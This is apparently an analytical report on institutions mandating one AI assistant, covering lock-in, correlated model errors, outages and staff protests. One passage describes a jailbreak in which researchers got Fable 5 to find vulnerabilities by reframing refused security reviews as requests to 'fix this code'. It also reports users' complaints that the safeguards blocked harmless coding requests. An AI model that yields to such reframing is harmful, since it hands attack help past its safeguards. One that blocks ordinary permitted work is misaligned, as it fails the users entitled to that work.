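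### Rules that make leaving cheaper

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22 on 3 April 2025, telling US agencies to include terms in their AI contracts that protect them from dependence on one vendor. These terms cover the transfer of knowledge to the agency, the portability of data and models, and clear pricing. The requirements apply to solicitations issued since the autumn of 2025 and to later extensions of older contracts. GSA still cited the memorandum as current policy in its September 2026 announcement.

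The memorandum's timing is right, because an agency can obtain such terms most easily before it signs. The memorandum binds agencies, but an agency that neglects it faces no obvious penalty. HHS gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025, months after OMB issued these instructions, and by the following October it was describing Claude as the only tool that met its needs. GSA says OneGov does not create lock-in, because agencies choose their products and must still follow the usual ordering rules, including getting quotes. But the HHS notice shows how an agency can ask for an exception to those rules.

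Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes a proposed clause under which the government could pursue the costs of decommissioning an AI system if the vendor breached certain principles. The clause wouldn't help an agency that wanted to switch only because it had found a better assistant.

The European Union has gone further and put duties on the vendor. Its Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers cloud services, very probably including an assistant that an institution buys as an online service. The vendor can require at most two months' notice before a customer starts to switch. It must normally complete the transition within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible, and must then keep the customer's data available for at least another 30 days. Vendors may currently charge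 no more than the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge at all.

The Act doesn't forbid fixed-term contracts with a penalty for leaving early, so an institution with eleven months left on its contract may still owe much of the money. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some older contracts, those for custom-made services and those with smaller providers. A contract for a standard assistant from a large vendor is in neither group.

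How much this helps depends on what makes up the switching cost. Suppose the $150 per seat consists of $30 for accreditation, $35 for connectors, $25 for prompts and agents, $5 for memory and $55 for training. A right to export data might save most of the $5 and perhaps $15 of the $25, since the vendor would have to hand over the text of the prompts but wouldn't have to make its agents run in a competitor's product. That would lower the total to about $130, and the most the incumbent can charge for a one-year renewal from $390 to $370. Abolishing exit fees saves more where a vendor charges them, but neither measure reduces the cost of training.

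The EU Data Act gives the right to switch providers to the customer, which under a mandate is the institution. An employee can't use the Act to demand a different assistant at work.

### The institution's threat to leave

The theory of switching costs is mostly about prices, but a vendor can also exploit those costs by neglecting its product. If leaving costs an institution $150 a seat, the vendor can let its assistant become worth up to $150 less per seat than a rival at the same price, over the period the institution is considering, and still keep the contract. With 10,000 seats, the institution could lose up to $1.5 million in value to bad summaries, refusals and slow answers.

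In the game that Clark and colleagues describe, a vendor that profits from a fault repairs it only for a customer who would otherwise leave. Suppose a vendor saves money by moving an institution to a cheaper model, which makes the assistant worth $100 less per seat per year than a rival at the same price, and that switching costs $150 per seat. An institution that looks one year ahead would lose money by switching, so it stays, and the vendor can ignore its complaint. An institution that looks two years ahead would gain $200 for the same $150, so its threat to leave is credible. Institutions that plan one annual budget at a time therefore have a weaker bargaining position than they need to.

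An institution's influence over the vendor tends to shrink as each month adds more saved prompts, agents and habits, so it is greatest just before the institution first signs. Tillipman made the same point about the dollar offers, writing that "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". An institution can slow this down by keeping a second assistant approved and in use by some of its staff, which made the move at HHS possible.

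A low price in the first year may make up for a high price in the second, but the savings go to the institution's budget, while users put up with faults the vendor no longer has to fix. Their managers may agree with every complaint and still renew the contract, because moving everyone to another system would cost more than the faults do.

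## Shared errors and shared outages

When a thousand people use the same assistant, they share its mistakes and all lose service when it goes down. The average user may still be better off, since an institution that replaces several mediocre assistants with one good one will probably see fewer errors in total. But the errors will come in clusters, and each user will be less likely to notice them.

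### Why the mistakes do not average out

Suppose N caseworkers at a benefits agency each ask the assistant about one claim a week, and each answer is wrong with probability p. The expected number of wrong answers each week is Np, whether or not the errors are related.

The spread around that average does depend on how the errors are related. Each caseworker's error has variance p(1 − p). If the errors are independent, the variance of the total is just the sum, Np(1 − p). If any two caseworkers' errors have correlation ρ, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p), so the variance of the total is

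Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The same bracket gives the effective number of independent judgements, N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. This is the number of independent caseworkers whose average error rate would vary as much as that of the N correlated ones. For 1,000 caseworkers and an error rate of 2%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Expected errors per week | Standard deviation | Effective number of judgements |
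|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 14.7 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 77 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 | 1 |

As N grows, the effective number of independent judgements approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, that limit is about 3.3, however many caseworkers the agency hires.

If a fault gave 320 caseworkers a wrong answer in one week out of sixteen, and nobody got one in the other fifteen, the correlation would be about 0.3. The average would still be 20 wrong answers a week. An appeals team that can reopen 40 cases a week would almost never have too much work if the errors were independent, but it would need eight weeks to deal with the 320.

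Correlated errors also make a second check less effective. If a colleague separately puts the same claim to the assistant, both get a wrong answer with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 2%, that probability is 0.04% if errors are independent and 0.63% if their correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, the second check catches about two-thirds of the errors, but an agency that assumed independence would expect it to catch 98%.

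The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, and the true figure depends on the work. Caseworkers who all apply the same housing rule will make the same error if the assistant misreads it. At a university where one person wants a translation and another wants help with statistics, the correlation between their errors could be close to zero even though both use the same product. People without an assistant also share errors, for instance when their manual is out of date.

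An agency also has a good reason to want correlated answers, because two families in the same circumstances should get the same decision. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) count greater consistency as a likely gain when algorithms replace individual judgement. "Algorithmic monoculture" usually means that everyone making a certain kind of decision uses the same algorithm.

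### Would another assistant make the same mistakes?

A mandate causes only the errors that a choice of assistants would have prevented. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all misread the housing rule, an agency that let its caseworkers choose among them would have much the same cluster of errors.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that systems built from the same data or models tend to treat the same people the same way. If so, an institution that replaces ChatGPT with a version of Copilot running on OpenAI's model will keep many of the same errors.

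*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on a large scale. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, they matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On Hugging Face's questions, which usually have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

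After accounting for other features such as accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, sharing a developer raised the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect than the developer on Helm, where a model one standard deviation more accurate matched the others about 5 points more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

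An institution that adds an assistant from another developer therefore gets some independence, but less than it might expect. It may get the least from the most accurate assistants, which it would most want to buy. However, the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions. The matching rates also can't serve as ρ in the variance formula, because they leave out every question that either model answered correctly.

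Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that such findings depend heavily on how much agreement one expects by chance. If two unconnected models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, and half the questions are easy, each model is right 70% of the time. From that figure alone, one would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 58% of the questions. The actual figure would be 70.5%, because both models do worse on the same questions.

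To allow for this, Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from both leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In their version, the probability that model j is right about item i is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, aᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. Including dᵢ greatly reduced the unexplained correlation between models and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

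That might mean the models share errors only because some questions are hard. But the method infers difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot they all share can look like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation among them could not be distinguished from noise, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

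An institution can largely avoid this dispute by testing both assistants on its own cases and counting how often the second makes the same mistake as the first. If both fail because the cases are hard, a second licence won't help, so the shared errors are no argument against having just one.

### Whether people copy the errors

Shared errors do less damage if the people using the assistant catch them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked at this in forecasting, where everyone eventually learns the right answer. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probabilities of 568 events on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their errors (the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't) had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. By the formula for effective numbers, three such models are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters,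 slightly fewer than Spiro's figure of 1.3.

The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are, because their errors are all calculated from the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

Spiro then tested whether human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They had moved slightly, but people's forecasts were also moving towards the truth as news came in, and after Spiro accounted for this, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

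Metaculus forecasters are also a poor guide to how office staff respond to AI output. The forecasters had little reason to copy the models, because their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. A new caseworker with forty claims to finish by Friday has much more reason to accept what the assistant writes.

Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters tended to make errors on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories. Five categories are too few to establish much, but the result fits Spiro's suggestion that models learned human biases from their training data. If so, an official's own intuition may also be a less independent check on the assistant's answers than the official thinks.

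### When a more accurate tool makes a group do worse

The agency example held the error rate fixed. Even if the shared assistant were more accurate than the alternatives, the group might not do better overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen even without an unusual fault.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately than either firm would. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm had ranked the candidates itself, it might have spotted an excellent candidate whom the algorithm had wrongly placed fifth.

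The result requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either ranking must be better on average than the second choice in that ranking. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when the firm that chose first used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use regardless of what the other does. Yet the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it.

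The proof begins with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the firms' own rankings. If one firm uses it, the first condition implies that the second firm prefers to make its own ranking. If the algorithm were almost perfect, the second firm would want to use it too, so at some accuracy in between, the second firm is indifferent between the two options. By the second condition, either option is then worth less to it than if both firms made their own rankings. With a very slightly better algorithm, both firms use it, and both are worse off than if both made their own rankings.

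The two conditions hold in some standard models of ranking and fail in others. They always hold in the Mallows model, where rankings that put more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely. In another standard model, Plackett-Luce, a shared ranking does no harm. In one simulation with 15 candidates, a firm did better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

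The losses in the paper's numerical examples are mostly small. In one with three candidates, the firms together do about 4% worse with the algorithm, and in another with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The firms lose nothing once the algorithm is far more accurate than they are.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when each firm does what is best for itself, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement, regardless of the number of firms and sources of advice. This assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as advice becomes more biased, and it disappears when the bias is extreme. Because it is a worst-case bound, it gives little information about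 the typical loss.

In both models, separate firms each ignore the harm their choices do to the others. An institution that requires one assistant in every department bears all of the harm itself, so it has more reason to look for it. But the harm may be hard to find because, as Kleinberg and Raghavan warn, it can persist at a low level without any dramatic failure to draw attention to it.

Kim and colleagues looked for such effects in a simulated job market, using 20 models' ratings of 60 real CVs for 30 real jobs. In one version, each firm interviewed the 25% of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% had none. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have had none, because all the firms would have interviewed the same people.

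In another version, each firm could hire only one person. Firms did worse when they all used the same model than under any other arrangement involving AI. They did best when they used the latest model from each developer, even though these models' errors were more correlated than the errors of models picked at random, so accuracy mattered more than variety. The applicants who found jobs got closest to their first choice when every firm used the same model, since the people it favoured received several offers.

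Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics have exaggerated the danger of exclusion. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are, and it could just as easily treat a disadvantaged group better as worse.

This argument is convincing for hiring but doesn't carry over to benefits, where the number of successful claims isn't fixed. If an assistant wrongly advises that a claimant doesn't qualify, nobody else gets the money. If the claimant appeals and the second official consults the same assistant, the appeal may well fail for the same reason. Hedden and Raghavan accept that people have a better chance with several algorithms when everybody above a fixed score succeeds.

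### Why asking again may not help

A developer might try to reduce shared errors by training several versions of a model on the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out when this succeeds for models that sort items into two categories. They measured how often all the versions get the same item wrong.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one claim in a thousand is of a rare type and the training data contain 1,000 claims. The probability that the data include none of that type is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if they include none, every version trained on them may get those claims wrong. Reducing that probability to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9.2 times as much. In general, Cohen and colleagues proved that making a joint failure less likely than γ can require an amount of data proportional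 to log(1/γ). Training more versions on the same data doesn't remove this requirement.

Other errors come from random choices during training, and training several versions does help with these. Let q be the probability, below one half, that a single version gets a certain item wrong. Suppose also that when the random choices stay the same and only the data sample changes, the prediction for that item differs with probability at most s. Then for at least a share 1 − √s of samples, the probability that k versions all fail is no more than

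(2q + √s)ᵏ

With q at 5%, s at 1% and three versions, this limit is 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples.

An employee can catch some errors by asking the approved assistant the same question again, but not reliably. Chat assistants usually choose their words partly at random. If the first answer left out a "not" by chance, the second may well include it, and the contradiction gives the employee a reason to check. But if the model's training didn't cover a rule change from last spring, it will probably give the same wrong answer both times, and the employee may trust it more for having asked twice.

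### Noticing an error

Users can't complain about a mistake they haven't noticed, and comparing two assistants is an easy way to notice one. Suppose the approved assistant has given a wrong answer, a second assistant would also be wrong half the time, and their wrong answers would match 60% of the time, as on Helm. The user would then see the same wrong answer twice in 30% of cases and a disagreement in the other 70%. So comparing assistants would reveal most mistakes even if their errors were strongly correlated. The user would still have to find out which answer was right, and would sometimes waste time on a disagreement caused by the second assistant's error.

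Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it graded wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, in some cases especially those from the same company. An institution that checks its assistant's work with another model from the same developer should therefore expect to miss some errors.

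These findings are about models, and people have other ways to notice mistakes. An experienced caseworker often knows the rule, and a colleague or a claimant's lawyer may point out the error. A mandate probably hides the most errors from inexperienced staff, who would have the most trouble spotting them without another system's answer to compare.

A single assistant may make errors easier to find for somebody who can look across the whole institution. Hedden and Raghavan suggest this is true of discrimination in hiring, because outcomes under a shared algorithm depend directly on one ranking instead of on how many rankings interact. Similarly, an auditor at the benefits agency would spot 320 wrong answers about one housing rule more easily than 20 unrelated errors. The agency could then correct the assistant's instructions once, whereas with four assistants it would have to test and correct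 each one.

The agency gets this advantage only if somebody puts the reports together. If 320 caseworkers each quietly correct a bad answer, or assume they misunderstood it, nobody will see the pattern.

### Nineteen days without the newest Claude

When everyone at an institution relies on the same AI assistant, an outage affects them all at once. If the assistant is unavailable for 0.5% of working hours, each employee loses access for about nine hours a year. If those hours fell at different times for different employees, a colleague who still had access could take over an urgent job.

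The best-documented recent shared outage came from a government order. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations working on defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

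Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also judged that the order's scope made selective compliance impractical. As a result, even American companies with no foreign staff lost access to the models. The government allowed a set of US organisations to resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

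The suspension caused frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). There is much less public evidence of how customers responded. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers presumably went back to the models they had been using three days earlier.

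The partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, were the most exposed. Anthropic had announced on 2 June that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, claims that all partners lost Mythos 5 and that the order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, 11 days after it had gained access. But Mythos 5 was only three days old, so ENISA's earlier access must have been to something else, probably the preceding Mythos Preview, which the order didn't cover.

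The episode is a weak test of dependence because customers had used the new models only briefly. The Department of Health and Human Services had more to lose when it shut off Claude in March and switched to other assistants it had already approved.

Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy* told chief information officers that relying on a single model was a "fatal liability" and that they should pay for backups. The advice is sensible, but "fatal" is too strong for June 2026, when even a customer who bought only from Anthropic still had a capable assistant. Forrester's *Total Recall* concluded more modestly that customers now have to consider who can switch a model off and with how little warning.

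The right backup depends on who cuts off access. An older model from the same vendor was enough in June but would have been useless to the health department in March. A second American vendor might not have offered an equally advanced replacement in June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

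A mandate can also make an outage easier to manage. The institution knows which service has stopped, can tell everyone at once what to use instead, and can ask the vendor for help under its contract. If its staff were using a dozen private accounts, it might not know which work was affected.

### One report that changed the model for everyone

The June order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Forrester cites, the model refused to review some code for security problems but then complied when asked to "fix this code", in a process that took several manual steps.

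Anthropic thought the risk was small because older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to stop the technique. This change, prompted by one report, was in effect for every user less than three weeks after the order. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

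The change also had a drawback for every user, because the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Many users had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, as Anthropic acknowledged on the day of the suspension. They wanted narrower safeguards, but the change followed the Amazon report and made them broader.

This was partly for good reasons. Helping an attacker can do far more harm than refusing to help a programmer, and the Amazon researchers could demonstrate a specific failure. But their report had also reached a government that could take the model off the market, and few complaints from ordinary users do. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer can repair a model for everyone within weeks, but much weaker evidence that an employee with a well-documented complaint could get the developer to do so.

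Anthropic says it will keep working to reduce how many harmless requests the classifier blocks. It has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit new ways around the safeguards. The programme is for dangerous requests that get through, so it doesn't help a programmer whose harmless request was blocked.

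## Protest by employees and faculty

An employee who notices a wrong answer can report it, but the report usually passes through several people before reaching anyone who could change the assistant. Employees who want a different assistant sometimes protest openly instead. Amazon's engineers did so in the winter of 2025–26 and got the tools they had asked for. Faculty at California State University protested a contract with OpenAI but failed to stop it.

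### How a complaint loses its detail

Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency notices that the approved assistant applies last year's income limit to couples. She could show the exact fault with her question, the assistant's answer and the current rule. But the conversation includes a claimant's name and earnings, so she leaves it out of her report to the help desk and writes only that the assistant "gets income limits wrong".

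The help desk technician can check that the service is running and that the employee has the right licence. He doesn't know benefits law, so he reminds her to check what the assistant writes and closes the case. The administrator who manages the contract sees only a monthly count of 40 reports about the assistant, 31 of them about logging in. Every three months she meets the vendor's account manager, whose job is to keep the agency as a customer. They talk about an outage, the renewal and the number of active users, and the administrator mentions that some staff have doubts about accuracy. If the vendor didn't train the model, somebody there must persuade the developer to investigate. A report of "doubts about accuracy" doesn't give an engineer a specific error to test.

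Nobody in this example behaved badly. Each person passed on what mattered for their own job, and the income limit didn't matter to any of them. The agency could fix this easily, because an engineer needs only one complete example to reproduce a fault. If the caseworker had replaced the real name and earnings with invented ones, and everyone after her had attached the text, her report alone might have been enough.

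An institution won't replace its AI assistant because of one bad answer, even a well-documented one. It needs to know how many people are dissatisfied, and it may not learn this if it doesn't ask. In autumn 2025, California State University surveyed its students, faculty and staff about AI and received more than 94,000 responses. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) pointed out that the survey did not ask respondents whether they agreed with spending millions on a contract with OpenAI.

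A petition shows managers how many people object, which a help desk report does not, but they learn little about which tasks went wrong because everyone has signed the same few sentences.

### Amazon's engineers ask for Claude Code

Amazon released its own coding assistant, Kiro, in July 2025. That November two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, told engineers in a memo that Kiro was now the company's "recommended AI-native development tool". Amazon would keep supporting tools already in use but did not plan to support any more from other companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). The policy seemed to exclude OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor. Amazon had marked Codex "Do Not Use" in October after an assessment of about six months. It had also briefly given Claude Code that label,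 but removed it after a reporter asked.

Amazon said it had no explicit ban on Claude Code, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider. But engineers needed formal approval to use it for production work or live products, according to Briefly's *Amazon limits on Claude Code frustrate employees*, which draws on the same reporting.

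Amazon said in the memo that it was concentrating on Kiro because it wanted its engineers' help in shaping the product, and it promised to use their feedback to improve it. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, also saw the restrictions as a way to improve Kiro. This is a sensible motive, since engineers who work with a tool all day will find many of its faults before customers do. Amazon's engineers could also complain much more directly than the caseworker could, because their employer made the product. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) instead emphasised the protection of proprietary code and customer data.

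Kiro runs Anthropic's Claude models inside Amazon's own software. Engineers who preferred Claude Code were therefore objecting mainly to that software, including how it handled files and organised tasks, rather than to the underlying model.

By February 2026, about 1,500 Amazon employees had endorsed the formal adoption of Claude Code in an internal forum thread. Engineers who helped sell Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for using other companies' AI products, including Claude Code, had the best argument because they had to recommend a tool they couldn't freely use themselves. One employee wrote that customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff.

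Amazon said that about 70% of its software engineers had used Kiro at least once in January, though that figure doesn't show how many used it regularly.

Amazon changed its position in early May. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that Jim Haughwout, the company's vice president for software builder experience, announced that Claude Code was becoming available to employees and that Codex would follow a week later, both running on Bedrock. A spokesperson said that Amazon had long believed no single approach suited every team, and that it was offering more tools now that both ran on its cloud. The spokesperson added that teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and gave a figure of 83% of engineers. That figure can't be compared with January's 70% without knowing how Amazon counted, and the company had been encouraging Kiro use with its KiroRank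 leaderboard.

### Why Amazon probably gave way

Amazon's stake in Anthropic doesn't explain the timing. Amazon had already invested about $8 billion when it sent the November memo. By February the stake was worth more than $60 billion, and the restrictions were still in place. Wanting to support Anthropic also wouldn't explain why Amazon allowed Codex, which competes with Claude Code.

Amazon's interest in selling both tools through Bedrock is a better explanation. Letting its engineers use them there kept their work on Amazon's cloud and meant that sales staff no longer had to explain why Amazon restricted its engineers' use of tools it sold. Amazon said that the tools now ran on its cloud, which may fully explain when it allowed Codex. This explains the timing for Claude Code less well, because Bedrock customers could already use Claude Code in February.

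The engineers could also support their case with a comparison that managers could check. They can give Kiro and Claude Code the same programming task, run the same tests on the results and see which needed more correction. An official who thinks another assistant writes clearer letters would find this harder to prove, particularly if the network blocks that assistant.

The engineers' scarce skills may have helped their protest, since a good software engineer can find another job more easily than most people. Amazon competes for some of the people who build these tools. In October it hired Pedram Rezaei, who had spent 20 years at Microsoft, to work on Kiro and on Quick, its workplace assistant. He was the latest of several Microsoft executives to make the move that year, according to *Amazon hires a Microsoft AI leader to help build its tools* (Bishop, 2026). But ordinary engineers may have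 had less bargaining power than he did. In the week of the reversal, Orosz reported that the chief executives of Amazon and Meta thought teams of five to ten developers did better work than teams of 50. The accounts of the protest describe frustrated engineers but don't mention a wave of resignations.

The protest probably mattered because it became public. Amazon had already withdrawn one label after a single question from a reporter, and the forum thread reached the press about three months before the company gave way. The most plausible explanation is that the publicity made it embarrassing for Amazon to keep refusing, and that it could agree easily because of Bedrock. Without the thread, Amazon might have reached the same decision later.

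Hirschman predicted that people who can't leave will complain, and many of Amazon's engineers did. But they asked for permission to stop using Kiro. They won access to two other tools, which is different from getting Amazon to fix Kiro.

Kiro changed over the following months. In August Amazon released Kiro Crew, an open-source system that lets a developer give tasks to several Kiro agents and leave them to run unattended, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). By October Kiro also had memory that carried over between sessions, according to its page *Move beyond AI coding to agentic engineering*. No public evidence links these substantial additions to the engineers' complaints, and Kiro's strong competitors and paying customers outside Amazon would be reason enough to make them. The May decision may even have reduced useful criticism, since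 an engineer annoyed by Kiro can now open Claude Code instead of explaining what is wrong.

In October Amazon told its engineers that long-term outcomes were the best way to judge them. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, called measures such as token use and the adoption of AI tools "deeply flawed", but said they had so far correlated well with results. An engineer judged by outcomes has less reason to use Kiro just to be seen using it, although Terkowitz still urged everyone to use AI.

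### Microsoft ends a trial

Microsoft's staff also preferred Claude Code to the company's own product, and Microsoft took it away from many of them. The company had begun giving employees access to it in December 2025, including developers, designers and project managers. Engineers were to use it alongside GitHub Copilot CLI, Microsoft's command-line coding assistant, and report how the two compared. Staff seem to have preferred Claude Code mainly because it had features that Copilot CLI lacked, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*, which drew on reporting by The Verge.

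In May 2026, the same month that Amazon opened up, news came out that Microsoft's Experiences and Devices division would have to stop using Claude Code by 30 June. The division includes the teams that make Windows, Outlook, Teams and Surface computers. Rajesh Jha, who led it, said that Claude Code had been an important part of what the company learned from the trial, but that Copilot CLI was "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub" to suit Microsoft's own code and security needs. Microsoft owns GitHub.

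Jha's argument deserves to be taken seriously because it is about voice. A Microsoft engineer who finds a fault in Copilot CLI can take it to colleagues at GitHub, whereas a fault in Claude Code has to go to Anthropic, for which Microsoft is one of many customers. The staff may therefore have a weaker tool but more influence over it. Whether they benefit depends on how quickly GitHub adds the features they missed, many of which the trial should have identified.

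Cost was probably the other reason for cancelling the licences. Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June, so cancelling by then kept them out of the next year's budget. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, put the cancellations in the context of companies that had pushed staff to use as much AI as possible and then found it expensive.

Savelieva's (2026) study of the rollout, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, suggests that the tools were useful. It followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. Those who adopted an agent merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted throughout the four months studied. The study covers both Claude Code and Copilot CLI, so this figure supports giving engineers one of them, but not choosing one over the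 other. The study also didn't measure the value of the changes. Savelieva found that people first tried the agents mainly through their social networks at work, so Claude Code's popularity may partly reflect what colleagues were using.

Microsoft asked its staff to compare Claude Code with another product, and it apparently knew they preferred Claude Code before it chose the other. Windows Central reported that this preference was widespread but did not describe an organised protest like Amazon's.

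Kanchwala reports in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, citing The Information, that by October Microsoft had cut its planned spending of $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology by a third. At Meta, which was also directing staff to its own tools, the number of Claude Code users had fallen from about 60,000 to 30,000. Amazon's decision in May was therefore not a sign that large technology companies were generally giving way to their engineers.

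### ChatGPT for a whole university system

California State University licensed ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, for all its campuses but did not require anyone to use it. *A dirty secret in disguise*, by DeHoyos, recounts that when the Chico campus announced the product in March 2025, its IT division told students and employees that the initiative did not mandate the use of AI. Professors could encourage or ban AI in their courses, and students could use other assistants. The university bought the product for people who hadn't asked for it, but it did not impose a single-assistant mandate.

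The university's chief procurement officer signed the first contract, worth about $17 million, on 17 January 2025, without competitive bidding. In an internal planning document from December 2024, obtained by NPR, university leaders described a partnership with OpenAI as a "huge branding" opportunity. Ed Clark, the system's chief information officer, said the university chose OpenAI because its offer was the most cost-effective way to reach more than half a million people. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because there were no competing bids.

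LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* gives enough figures to work out what each place cost.

| Period | Price | Users covered | Price per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | about $1.9 million | 40,000 | about $48 for six months |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | $15 million | 500,000 | $30 a year |
| From July 2026, for three years | $13 million a year | 675,000 | about $19 a year |

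The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026) reports that about 47% of staff and students had activated an account under the licence. The system has roughly 533,000 students and employees, so this is about 250,000 people, and the new contract costs about $52 a year for each activated account. In the autumn 2025 survey, 84% of students said they used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those used the university's version, and the vast majority used the free one.

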